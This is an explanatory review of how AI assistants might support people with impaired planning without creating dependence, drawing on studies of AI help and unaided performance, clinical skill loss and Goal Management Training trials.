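# AI Assistance That Fades: Supporting Impaired Planning Without Creating Dependence

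## What is impaired planning, and what does it mean for help to fade?

Executive dysfunction is an impaired ability to plan, start, order, monitor and adjust actions towards a goal. It often follows a brain injury or stroke, and also occurs in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), dementia and psychotic illnesses such as schizophrenia. People who have it may speak fluently and know exactly what they want, but still miss appointments, leave bills unpaid or stop halfway through cooking a meal. Relatives and paid carers have long helped by reminding them and talking them through tasks. AI assistants built on language models, which reply to requests in text or speech, can now do part of that work at any hour. They can break an errand into ordered steps and read them out one at a time.

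People keep some skills only by using them, and a person whose assistant does all their planning gets little practice. Fading is the planned reduction of help as the person takes over the task. Whether and how far help can fade depends on which part of planning is impaired, what caused the impairment and what the help was for.

### One errand, stage by stage

Psychologists usually divide solving a practical problem into stages. *Enhancing problem-solving in acquired brain injury* (Waterson, 2026) uses a common set of four: representing the problem, planning, execution and evaluation. An ordinary errand involves all four. Suppose a woman has ten days of blood pressure tablets left, and her doctor's surgery will not renew the prescription until a nurse has checked her.

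She first has to see that there is a problem. She may look at the shrinking packet every morning without realizing that it will run out. Some people do not know that their planning is impaired. This poor insight is common after brain injury, and it is partly why Waterson left self-report questionnaires out of his review of treatments.

Next she needs options. She could phone the surgery, book on its website, or ask the pharmacist whether the check can happen there. A person who can only think of phoning is stuck if the line is busy. Another may think of plenty of options but ignore money or time, such as by suggesting a taxi they cannot afford. Some researchers consider this stage the most complex, and so especially vulnerable to brain damage, because it draws on several mental abilities at once.

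She then has to put the steps in order. She should check her work rota before she books, and book before she asks her brother for a lift. As Waterson points out, a person can understand a problem well and still put the steps of the solution in an illogical order.

People with a sound plan can still be unable to start it. In *No Way Out Except From External Intervention*, a collection of first-hand accounts by autistic people, a participant named Lisa describes being unable to pick up a book that she wanted to read and that lay right next to her. *Prospective Memory Impairment and Executive Dysfunction in Prefrontal Lobe Damaged Patients* (Carlesimo, di Paola and colleagues, 2014) describes the same failure in a laboratory test of G.P., an eighteen-year-old with damage to the front of the brain after a road accident. On each of four occasions, he had to carry out four small actions, such as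 switching on a light, after fifteen minutes had passed. He never started unprompted, while healthy people his age did so on an average of 3.6 of the four occasions. When the examiner then asked whether he remembered that he was supposed to do something, he carried out 15 of the 16 actions correctly with no other help, about as many as the healthy group.

The examiner's question was a prompt, a cue that helps a person act. Prompts differ in level, meaning how much of the task they do for the person, from a bare alert to the full answer. The question was only an alert, because it didn't mention the light or any other action, and it was enough for G.P. But in the laboratory he was given a finished plan, and he also did poorly on some planning tests, so he might need more help in daily life.

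Once she has started, the woman has to keep her goal in mind. She picks up her phone to call the surgery, sees a message from a friend, and twenty minutes later has answered six messages but still hasn't called. Psychologists call this a capture error, and everyone makes them. *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour* gives the example of a person who sits down to pay bills and drifts into email. After brain injury the problem can be far more severe. *Towards Validation of a New Computerised Test of Goal Neglect* describes people who understand and remember what a task requires but still disregard it, to the point where they cannot cook a meal.

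Lastly, she has to change the plan when something goes wrong. If her brother's car breaks down on the morning of the check-up, she can take a bus or ring the surgery to move the appointment. A person who cannot adjust may go on waiting for the car, or give up and never book again.

Many people who fail at this errand could describe it well. Clinicians speak of the frontal lobe paradox when a patient with frontal lobe damage describes a sensible plan in an interview but cannot carry it out at home. The evidence for the paradox is weaker than its reputation suggests. Newstead, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*, found 28 documents on the subject, and nearly half of the academic texts since 2000 were position articles based on a few case studies from 1936 to 1986. Still, Olivares, Martínez-Pernía and colleagues (2026), in *Executive Dysfunction*, cite research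 in which conventional tests failed to detect executive dysfunction in up to 58 per cent of people with traumatic brain injury, probably because the tests are much more structured than daily life. An assistant that assesses its user's planning from conversation alone could also miss the impairment.

### Three kinds of decision

The errand also involves choices, some more important than others. The woman chooses a goal when she decides to stay on the tablets rather than ask her doctor about stopping them. She chooses among options when she decides to use the website rather than the phone. She chooses the next step when she decides, with the booking page open, to check her rota before clicking on a time.

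Olivares and colleagues distinguish planning, which they define as setting goals and organising the steps to reach them, from decision-making, the ability to weigh the results of different actions. A person can lose part of one and keep the other. Someone who never manages to start a task may have firm and reasonable views about their own treatment, and an assistant that supplies the next step doesn't interfere with those views. An assistant that also picks the option or the goal takes over something the person could perhaps still do.

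### Causes, and how they change over time

How much planning recovers without training depends heavily on the cause. Waterson cites an estimate that three in four people with an acquired brain injury, a category that includes stroke, develop executive impairment. Recovery from a traumatic injury is fastest in the first six months and then levels off, usually below the person's earlier ability. Executive function seems to improve least. *Longitudinal changes in cognitive ability following traumatic brain injury* (Loizidou, Christoforou and Constantinidou, 2026) pooled 21 studies with 972 participants, most of whom had moderate or severe injuries. Memory, processing speed, verbal ability and visuospatial ability all improved slightly, by 0.27 to 0.38 standard deviations, but executive function showed no significant change.

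Although the group average is stable, it is a poor forecast for any one person. In one group of 48 survivors that Loizidou and colleagues describe, 22 per cent improved on executive tasks between 12 and 30 months after the injury, and 19 per cent got worse. Mild injuries have a better outlook, though *Resting‐State Brain Entropy Reveals Altered Neural Dynamics and Cognitive Associations* (2026) reports that patients still did worse than healthy people on a test of switching between rules at twelve months, when most other deficits had cleared.

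Cognition usually improves after a stroke, but planning is again among the abilities that improve least. Milosevich, Kusec and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Trajectories of Global and Domain-Specific Cognition After Stroke*, followed patients in Oxford for two years or more. By the end, the odds of being free of memory impairment were about sixteen times what they had been in the first weeks. For executive function they were about four times as high, the smallest gain of the five abilities tested. Executive function was also the only ability in which one group of patients fluctuated, doing better at one assessment and worse at the next. Only 105 of the initial 866 patients joined the long follow-up, and many of the others had died or declined to continue, so the results may overstate recovery.

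ADHD is developmental, so there is no earlier level of planning ability to return to. According to *Unraveling the spectrum* (2024), executive deficits already appear in preschool children with ADHD. These deficits often ease with age, but they also often last into adulthood. In schizophrenia, the impairment is usually present by the first episode of psychosis and then changes slowly, though researchers disagree about decline in later life. The common dementias are progressive, so a person with Alzheimer's disease will probably get worse over a few years at the things they can now do alone. A schedule that withdraws help month by month could suit a stroke patient in the first six months, but a person with dementia would need help to increase over time.

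### Restoration, compensation and strategy training

Rehabilitation can aim at the impaired ability or at the task. Restoration aims to improve the ability, and its classic method is drill. A patient repeats exercises for working memory, the capacity to hold and handle information for a few seconds, in the hope that planning will improve too. Drill has a poor record, at least for memory, where clinicians have tried it longest. *Memory rehabilitation* (Gopi, Wilding and Madan, 2022) found little evidence that repetitive practice restores function, although computer programs that adapt to the patient look more promising on tests.

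Compensation uses an aid or a workaround to get a task done without reducing the impairment. Examples include a phone alarm that rings when it is time to leave for a medical appointment and a label on a cupboard. Devices and software that support memory, attention or planning are called assistive technology for cognition. One example is Smart Steps AI, a phone app built on ChatGPT for people with brain injury. The user asks a question aloud and the app speaks the answer one step at a time. Waterson, who tested it, classes it as compensation because the app generates, selects and orders the solutions itself. A better result with the app would therefore not show what the user can do without it. Gopi and colleagues note that people with memory impairment need intensive training before they use such aids well.

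Strategy training teaches a person a routine for planning and for checking their own progress. In one version, the person learns to start a new problem by recalling how they handled a similar one. The woman with the tablets would ask herself how she got to the dentist last spring and build the new plan from that. Many reviewers classify such routines as compensation, because the damaged ability may be no better than before. But the difference between a learned routine and a phone matters a lot for fading, because the person always has the routine with them and can leave the phone at home.

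Gopi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berg and colleagues taught one group of memory-impaired patients several strategies, gave a second group drill and memory games, and left a third untrained. Both trained groups said that their memory had improved, but on objective tests only the strategy group had improved, so the patients' own sense of progress was a poor guide. The drill group scored much like the untrained group. The experiment tested memory, so judging whether strategy programmes help planning as much requires looking at the trials of those programmes.

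### Support meant to fade and support meant to stay

The idea that help should shrink comes from research on children. In 1976 the psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described how a tutor helped young children build a wooden pyramid they could not have built alone, and called this help scaffolding. The tutor repeatedly judged what the child could do and adjusted the help to match. In *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* (2004), Roy Pea, an education researcher at Stanford University, argued that educational researchers had since stretched the word to cover almost any assistance. He held that support must fade to count as scaffolding. He called support that stays in place distributed intelligence, meaning that the ability to do the task lies in the person and the tool together.

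Pea considered lasting support no worse than support that fades, and asked why support should fade at all when a tool is reliably available. Nobody expects people to learn to reach an upper floor without stairs, and statisticians don't practise working without their software. He called fading a "somewhat Puritanical concept" for people who are learning to set up their own supports. He proposed weighing the risk of losing the support against the effort of learning to do without it. Both are greater for a person with executive dysfunction than for a statistician. The learning takes longer and may fail, and useful devices do disappear. Waterson gives the example of NeuroPage, a reminder service for people with brain injury that became obsolete when its technology was no longer maintained.

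Pea objected to designers who promise the first kind of support and deliver the second. He reviewed a set of software tools for school science and found no evidence that any of them had faded, or that pupils could do the work once the tool was gone. He wanted proof for each learner that the support raised performance above what the learner could do alone, and that some process of fading then carried the performance over to unaided work. He also noticed that most of the tools let pupils decide when to ask for more help. He argued that a learner who does not know how to structure a problem can hardly know which help to choose, and needs "scaffolds for the scaffolds". This applies even more to people with executive dysfunction, because noticing that they are stuck and doing something about it are among the abilities that fail.

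### Need, reliance and dependence

Offloading means handing part of a mental task to an outside aid, for example by writing a shopping list or asking an assistant to plan the week. Whether it does harm depends on need, reliance and dependence, which people often confuse in everyday speech. A person needs an aid if they cannot do the task well enough without it. Reliance is how much they use the aid, whether or not they need it. Dependence is a need that the help itself has created, or has sustained when it could have shrunk.

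V.B., the second patient Carlesimo and colleagues studied, needs his diary and tablet and benefits from them. He suffered a severe head injury at the age of seven and later took a degree in philosophy. He had so much trouble keeping to his rehabilitation schedule that the treatment stopped. He uses the diary and tablet to follow his university course. He scored in the normal range on every test of executive function, so his trouble is with acting on an intention at the right moment, not with planning as a whole. He relies heavily on the tablet, but nothing suggests that it caused his need for it.

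People use help differently when they don't much need it. In *When Scaffolding Breaks*, Myung, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 157 South Korean pupils, aged 13 and 14, a language-model tool for writing in English that offered hints and steps instead of finished answers. The stronger pupils mostly used it for vocabulary and built the sentences themselves. Most of them could presumably have found the words in a dictionary, though more slowly.

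The weaker pupils in the same classes left the sentences to the tool, although writing them was the skill the lesson was meant to teach. The step-by-step guidance gradually discouraged them, and they relied on the tool more. This may be dependence, as Myung and colleagues call it. However, they closely read only fifteen pupils' conversations and observed three lessons, and pupils who find English hard would ask for more help anyway. To show that the tool had held these pupils back, the researchers would have to compare their unaided writing over time with that of similar pupils who never had it. The pupils' finished work would not show this either, because the tool raised the standard of what everyone handed in and their teacher found it harder to tell who was struggling.

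## Does help from AI weaken the ability to work without it?

To find out whether a tool weakens people's ability to work without it, researchers can give it to a randomly chosen group, take it away, and then give everyone the same test. Large random groups start out alike on average, so a difference in the results probably comes from the tool. Several teams have run such experiments with AI assistants since 2024, mostly on students and paid online participants. In some experiments, people who had used AI did worse alone than people who never had it, and in others they did better.

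### Fractions and reading questions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Grace Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults hired online. In the first, 354 people worked through fifteen fraction problems, some as simple as 5/6 − 1/3 and others with two or three steps. About half of them had an assistant built on GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, for the first twelve problems. The assistant had each problem and its solution in advance, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and this group did the last three problems alone. The control group did all fifteen alone. Anyone could skip a problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

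On the last three problems, the people who had lost the assistant solved 57 per cent and skipped 20 per cent, while the control group solved 73 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers wanted to leave out people who could not do fractions at all, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. People with the assistant could meet that threshold by copying its answers. That rule and an attention check removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with AI, which probably left more weak solvers in the AI group.

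The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, which the researchers used to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions it had already seen, and removed it when they removed the AI group's assistant, so that both groups lost something. The AI group solved 71 per cent of the final problems and the control group 77 per cent. The difference shrank from 0.42 standard deviations in the first experiment to 0.19. The AI group skipped 10 per cent of the problems and the control group 7 per cent, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

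In the third experiment, 201 people answered reading questions from practice papers for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The AI group had the assistant for the first five questions and the control group did not. Both groups then answered three questions unaided. The AI group got 76 per cent of these right and skipped 8 per cent, while the control group got 89 per cent right and skipped 1 per cent.

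After ten to fifteen minutes of help, accuracy fell in all three experiments, and people gave up more often in at least two. But the test followed within minutes, so the experiments don't show whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. People also lost the assistant all at once, whereas fading would have reduced the help in steps.

### Answers or hints

After the second experiment, the researchers asked the 308 people in the AI group how they had used the assistant. Sixty-one per cent said they had mainly asked for answers, and 27 per cent said they had asked for hints or explanations. Those who mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems alone, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group.

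This suggests that answers do the damage and hints are safe, but it doesn't prove it, because people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Someone who wanted to finish quickly would ask for answers and then put little effort into the last problems, regardless of how the assistant had affected them. The groups had similar scores on the three easy problems at the start, but those problems are a weak measure of motivation.

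Another 37 people had the assistant but said they never used it. They solved 89 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent for the control group. Neither group had any help, so the difference probably comes from the sort of person who turns help down. People who asked for answers could likewise differ from those who asked for hints, and Grace Liu and colleagues warn that the comparison between them is not necessarily causal.

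A fair comparison requires researchers to decide who gets which kind of help. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, with nearly a thousand high school pupils in mathematics lessons. The pupils were in Turkey, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication. One group practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A second used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. A third had only its usual materials, such as the textbook.

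Grades on the practice problems rose by 48 per cent with GPT Base and by 127 per cent with GPT Tutor. Once the tools were removed, the pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had AI. The safeguards in GPT Tutor prevented most of this harm. However, Bastani and colleagues report no matching gain in what the GPT Tutor pupils could do alone, so judging the tutor by their practice grades would have badly overestimated what it taught.

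GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in more than one way, so the trial cannot show whether the hints or the teachers' input mattered more. GPT Base also made mistakes, and PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes pupils copying them without understanding the material. Accuracy alone would not solve the problem, though, since Grace Liu's assistant had the right answer to every question and the people who had used it still did worse.

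### Small hints and heavy users

Smaller hints are not always safer. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave 132 American graduates puzzles that involved ordering six objects from a set of clues. Participants worked alone for eight minutes, then with or without help for twenty minutes, then alone again. The "AI" was a simple program that was always right. On request, it revealed the positions of three objects to one group and one object to another. Participants in these groups could ask once per puzzle, for a small points penalty.

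Wu and colleagues scored people by how many objects they placed correctly per minute. In the last phase, the group that had received larger hints did about as well as the group that had received none. The group that had received smaller hints did somewhat worse, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.08, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in twelve). The smaller hints gave the place of a single object, which sometimes repeated what the clues already revealed. Wu and colleagues suspect that these hints interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier. A prompt at a low level could likewise interrupt someone halfway through working out a plan without helping much.

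The study's most striking result came from comparing 24 of the heavy users, who asked for help on more than 40 per cent of the puzzles, with people who had asked for none but had started out equally fast and accurate. In the last phase, the heavy users took 116 seconds per puzzle, compared with 78 for the others, and placed fewer objects correctly. Light users did as well as their counterparts or slightly better. But this comparison, too, is between people who chose how much help to ask for, and people with similar early scores may still differ in patience or interest in puzzles.

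People who started out weaker asked for the larger hints on 37 per cent of puzzles, against 22 per cent for the stronger half, and asked sooner. At the end, the gap between the halves was wider among people offered these hints than among people who never had help. Each half contained only about twenty people, so the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### A term at university

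Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. In October 2026, Jing Liu (a different Liu), Sweet and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a trial that ran for a whole term. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* covered 2,379 undergraduates and their 30 instructors. Half the instructors, picked at random, added an AI study assistant to their course pages. It ran on GPT-4o and answered questions from the course materials.

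Among classes taking the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the assistant. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, though this estimate is less certain statistically. Students with the assistant also took part less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments, by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university.

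These are large effects for a tool that few students used. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, education professor Brendan Bartanen (2026) points out that about 15 per cent of the students with access ever used it, and about 40 per cent of those used it only once. If it harmed only its users, each of them would have had to lose nearly two standard deviations to lower the overall average by 0.29. A drop that large would move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom three per cent. Bartanen also notes that only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in its tutoring mode, which guides students towards an answer. The rest left it in the default mode, which gives them the answer.

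The grades may have been lower for other reasons. Having an official assistant may have encouraged students to use other AI tools, or the fifteen instructors who received it may, by chance, have marked more strictly. Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the study, told Palmer that it had produced no clear findings (*Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, 2026). The trial is a reason to test such tools before offering them to everyone, but it is poor evidence that using one weakens a student's own ability.

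### When people learn from the help

In a writing experiment with 2,238 adults, practising with AI taught more than practising alone (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025, *Learning from examples*). Nearly two-thirds of the 150 people who were given a description of the planned experiment predicted the opposite.

All participants first took a short lesson in five principles of clear writing, such as using fewer words. One group then practised by rewriting a job application letter with an AI tool that applied the principles for them. Another group practised without the tool, and a third did not practise. All three groups then rewrote a new letter without AI, with a cash bonus for letters ranked in the top tenth. The group that had practised with AI wrote better letters than the group that had practised without it, by 0.38 standard deviations, and the advantage was still there the next day. During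 practice, the AI group had typed about a quarter as much as the group without AI.

A second experiment, with 2,003 people, showed that the improvement came from seeing an example. Some participants only looked at a letter that the AI had rewritten, without being able to edit it, and they improved as much as those who practised with the tool. GPT-4o marked the letters and might have favoured writing in its own style, but human judges also preferred the AI groups' letters, by a small margin.

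Lira and colleagues suggest that writing is unusually easy to learn from examples. People can see a good letter's short sentences and clear layout at a glance, but the answer to a fraction problem does not show the method. Participants in the writing experiment also knew that they would be tested without AI and could earn money by doing well, whereas Grace Liu's participants had no such warning or reward. Finally, people in the writing experiment who had practised without AI wrote no better a day later than those who had not practised at all, so the AI group missed little by not practising unaided.

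A day plan from an assistant is like both the letter and the fraction answer. It shows the user a sensible order for errands, but usually not why the pharmacy has to come before the bus or how to rebuild the plan when the pharmacy is shut.

Several larger or longer trials have also found gains. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students over three semesters. Students learned more when their instructors designed AI tools for the class, although the students were no more active in the course or satisfied with it. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, an American exam for postgraduate study, learned as much from AI tutors as from human ones.

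Students did not always do better when help was held back. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* summarizes an experiment in which some students had to study alone before they could consult an AI tutor. They scored 0.21 standard deviations lower than students who could ask from the start. The students with free access tended to build their understanding gradually, asking when they got stuck.

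Results in school mathematics were again more modest. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested pupils a week after they had practised with or without an AI tutor. The most encouraging gains were only marginally significant, and they appeared where the AI was part of a programme that required pupils to get three answers right in a row before moving on. The study included more than 6,000 pupils, so it would probably have detected a large benefit.

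### Why unaided work might suffer

The simplest explanation is that people who copy a solution get less practice than people who work it out, so they learn less. The school trial fits this well, because the harm mostly disappeared when the tool made pupils do the work. So does the fraction study, because the control group had done a dozen more fraction problems. The explanation does not hold for the writing experiments, where people practised less but learned more, because the practice they skipped was teaching them little.

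Lower persistence is a second possible explanation, and the main evidence for it is the skipped problems. Grace Liu and colleagues suggest that once people are used to getting an answer in seconds, working alone feels slower and harder than before, but they did not test this directly. They treat skipping as a sign of low motivation because there was no penalty for a wrong guess. But people who have had less practice may also skip a problem because it really is harder for them, so lost practice could partly explain the skipping. In the writing experiment, where a good result could earn money, the people who had practised with AI showed no sign of giving up, and typed slightly more in the test than those who had practised alone.

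People may also misjudge what they can do. PsyPost reports a marked mismatch in the school trial between how much pupils thought they had learned and how they then performed. In the puzzle study, the weaker participants who had received large hints were the most likely to say they had found a strategy, although they did worse in the final phase. Such overconfidence would lead people to stop practising too early. Grace Liu and colleagues raise the opposite risk, that people who never struggle alone do not find out what they are capable of and give up too soon. Lira and colleagues found neither problem, as people who had practised with AI rated their own writing about the same as those who had practised without it.

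Each of the three explanations has a different remedy. If the problem is lost practice, the AI should leave part of the task to the person. If it is low persistence, people need to get used to slow progress again. If it is misjudged ability, they need to see how they perform without help. None of these experiments changed one of the three factors while holding the others constant, so they cannot show which remedy would help most.

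### Skills never learned and skills lost

Most of these experiments compared people who had used AI with people who had just been practising. The AI users' lower scores mainly show that they missed the improvement that came from practice. Losing a skill one already has is a different problem, and the best-known evidence on it comes from medicine.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared examinations done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three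 months after.

Nobody assigned the doctors to use AI or go without it, so the drop could have other causes, such as a change in season or in the mix of patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, made a similar point in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found growths of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2 per cent after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they used AI, but after adjustment for differences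 between patients, they kept none of the gain once it was removed.

The Norwegian trial doesn't settle the question either. It had no group of doctors who worked without AI throughout, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14. Its margin of error is also wide enough to include a moderate loss of skill among the experienced doctors. Together, the two studies make a loss of skill after a few months of using AI plausible but unproven. Both are also about spotting things on a screen, which is a very different task from planning a week.

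### People who already struggle to plan

The researchers tested online workers, pupils, students and doctors, none of them selected for executive dysfunction, and everyone in the puzzle study had a university degree. The harm could be larger in people with impaired planning, because resisting an easy answer takes the self-control they lack. People who struggle to start a task may be quicker to let an assistant start it, and those with poor insight may not notice that they have stopped doing a task they used to manage. The weaker puzzle-solvers, like the weaker pupils in the Korean writing lessons, relied on help more. But in Lira and colleagues' writing experiments, people who started out as poor writers gained as much from AI as good ones, so being weak at a task does not always make help harmful.

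The harm could also be smaller for people who have little unaided success to lose. In every experiment here, the control group would have attempted the problems anyway. But G.P., the young man with frontal lobe damage, acted only after a prompt, so without one he would have had no practice. For someone like him, an assistant that says only "there was something you had to do" may provide the kind of practice that AI help took away from the people solving fractions.

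Both can be true of one person. Suppose the woman with the blood pressure tablets can work out the steps of a plan but rarely gets started. She loses almost nothing if an assistant only tells her when to begin. If it also writes the plan, she loses practice at the part she can still do, and she may be less able to do it a year later. The experiments on healthy people make that risk credible, but they don't show how large it is for her.

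The nearest evidence comes from struggling, disadvantaged students with no known brain injury. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes AI mentoring that could not give them answers and focused on strategy and reflection. The mentoring supported their ability to manage their own learning, but the paper recommends longer follow-up. For people with executive dysfunction, the risk also depends on how much planning ability they could regain with practice, since an assistant can only hinder recovery that is possible.

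## Can people with executive dysfunction regain the ability to plan?

Many people with executive dysfunction can learn a routine for planning and use it in daily life, at least for some months. It is much less certain that the impaired ability itself recovers. Researchers have tested planning programmes on people with brain injuries, psychosis or ADHD, and on older adults whose planning has declined with age. People who receive the training usually improve, but people in the comparison group often do too.

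### A routine in five steps

The best-known programme is Goal Management Training, which the psychologist Ian Robertson devised in Cambridge in the 1990s. Its premise is that people need sustained attention to hold a goal in mind. When attention lapses, they make capture errors, in which another activity displaces the one they intended. *A randomized controlled trial of Goal Management Training for executive functioning* (Haugen, Stubberud et al., 2022) describes a participant who left her vacuuming to pay a bill and ended up watching videos.

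The training teaches people to interrupt themselves before this happens. Levaux, Larøi and colleagues (2012), in *Rehabilitation of Executive Functions in a Real-Life Setting*, list five stages. The person stops and takes in the situation, defines the goal, lists the steps towards it, learns them, and checks whether the result of each action matches the goal. If it doesn't, they begin again. The woman who needs her blood pressure tablets might say "stop" when she notices she is answering messages, and remind herself that she picked up the phone to book the nurse. She would list what she has to do (check the rota, book, ask her brother for a lift), go over the list until she knows it, and make the call. Then she would check that the appointment falls before the tablets run out.

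Haugen and colleagues taught a version of this to small groups in nine two-hour sessions over five weeks. The first three sessions were about noticing lapses. The therapists used a clapping exercise to show how easily attention slips and a card-sorting task to show how people act on autopilot. Participants also recorded their own slip-ups at home. In the fourth session they sorted cards again, this time saying "stop" to break the autopilot. The fifth session added a check of the "mental blackboard", meaning whatever they were holding in mind. In the sixth they stated their goals aloud while switching between five tasks.

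In the seventh session, participants worked on decisions and learned to treat stress as a signal to use the routine. In the eighth, they broke two large projects, moving house and planning a wedding, into smaller parts. The last session covered how to check whether their actions served the goal. Between sessions, participants at first practised for half an hour a day, with a daily text message as a reminder. From the seventh session on, they used the routine whenever they needed it.

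Levaux and colleagues describe in more detail how a therapist hands the work over to a patient. Their patient, G.O., was a 39-year-old man with schizophrenia who lived in a sheltered house. He always cooked the same few dishes and sometimes forgot to defrost the meat. He trained at home twice a week for eight weeks. In the first session the therapist explained the routine, and in the second they discussed the difficulties G.O. had had while cooking a meal under observation. In the third, G.O. memorised the five steps, using a method that keeps learners from making errors.

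Three sessions of paper exercises followed. For each exercise, G.O. wrote the situation, the goal and the steps on a sheet himself, then crossed off each step as he finished it and checked the result. He went on to cook increasingly difficult recipes and to clean the stairs and the living room. At first he filled in the sheet during the session, and later also beforehand as homework. He wrote plans for other situations too, such as fetching his medicine from the pharmacy.

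By the end he was meant to stop, plan and check without the therapist. He kept the sheet because he found it hard to memorise information. The therapist had therefore faded the help with planning but not the help with memory.

After the training, G.O. planned better, both when cooking and on everyday tasks he had not practised, and the benefits were still there two years later. But this was a single case with no comparison group, and the researchers chose the training because it suited him. His working memory was intact, he was aware of some of his difficulties, and he was keen to overcome them.

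### Trials with a comparison group

Haugen and colleagues tested the training on 81 people in Norway, with an average age of 25, who had a schizophrenia-type illness or early signs of psychosis. They randomly assigned 39 to the training and 42 to a waiting list, and everyone continued their usual treatment. The main measure was a 75-item questionnaire on executive problems in daily life, with higher scores meaning more problems. The trained group's average fell from 149 before the training to 133 six months after it, while the waiting-list group's fell from 137 to 135. Among the 37 people with enough data to judge individually, 10 of 19 in the trained group had clearly improved, compared with 2 of 18 on the waiting list. The largest gain was in starting tasks, which participants had rated as their worst problem.

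The trained group began with more problems and ended at about the same level as the others. Some of the improvement may therefore be regression to the mean, the tendency of people with unusually bad scores to score closer to the average next time. Participants also knew whether they had received the training, which could have influenced their answers.

Laboratory tests showed no benefit from the training. The average score on tests of attention, working memory and planning rose in both groups, if anything more in the waiting-list group. Both groups also got better at role-played tasks such as paying a bill. Participants had done the same tests three times, so they had probably learned how to do them. Without the waiting-list group, the researchers could easily have mistaken this practice effect for recovery.

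Comparing trained participants with people on a waiting list does not show whether the routine itself helps, because the trained participants also get attention from therapists and the company of people with similar problems. In *Rehabilitation of executive function in chronic paediatric brain injury*, Brandt, Finnanger and colleagues (2021) made a stricter comparison by randomly assigning 76 children to Goal Management Training or to a workshop about the brain, memory, sleep and stress. The children were aged 10 to 17, and all had had a brain injury or illness, such as a tumour or a stroke. Both courses had the same therapists and hours, and both involved parents and teachers.

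Six months later, parents in both groups reported fewer executive problems than before. The difference between the groups slightly favoured the workshop but was small enough to be chance. The children who had learned the routine did better on two laboratory tests, one of holding back wrong responses and one of controlling attention. The workshop group made about four fewer errors when cooking in a real kitchen without much guidance. Brandt and colleagues did not correct for the number of secondary measures they compared, so some of these differences may be flukes. They also warn that their trial was probably too small to detect a modest advantage for either course.

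*Cognitive rehabilitation in paediatric acquired brain injury* (Sargénius, Andersson and colleagues, 2023) reports what the families said when they were asked again after two years. The 38 children with usable answers had kept their improvement, whichever course they had taken. Every group took a course, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from growing up.

Software has not yet done better than the training it was compared with. In *Efficacy of Online Goal Management Training for Age-Associated Executive Impairment*, Zhu, D'Amico and colleagues (2021) gave 37 older adults a self-paced online version of the training, with a therapist in the background, and gave 25 others computerised "brain training". Both groups reported fewer problems afterwards, with no statistically significant difference between them. None of the participants had a psychiatric or neurological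 diagnosis, so they had less to gain than patients would. They also took longer than recommended to complete the course, which may have weakened its effect.

Remote training with a coach looks more promising. In *Fostering experiential learning of neurocognitive skills in brain injury tele-rehabilitation*, people with brain injuries practised in digital scenarios with coaching. They improved by 0.64 standard deviations on tests of attention and executive function and by 0.41 on a lifelike task that required them to pursue a goal. People who received only their usual treatment did not improve on either. The coaching may explain the better result, but so may the easier comparison, since usual treatment gave people nothing new to practise.

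### The results taken together

*Effectiveness of goal management training® in improving executive functions* (Stamenova and Levine, 2018) pooled results from 19 groups of adults, about 300 people in total, who had received the training. The table gives the average benefit in standard deviations.

| What the researchers measured | Just after training | At follow-up, usually six months later |
|---|---|---|
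| Laboratory tests of executive function | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Tests that imitate everyday tasks | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Patients' own ratings | 0.14 | 0.13 (could be chance) |
| Ratings by carers or therapists | 0.34 | 0.23 (could be chance) |
| Measures of daily living | 0.66 | 0.39 |

Stamenova and Levine conclude that the training leads to moderate improvements that usually last, except in the ratings. But the patients' ratings barely changed between the end of training and follow-up. The follow-up figure is less certain mainly because it comes from only seven groups, compared with sixteen just after training. The rise on laboratory tests is just as uncertain, because it is based on six groups with very different results.

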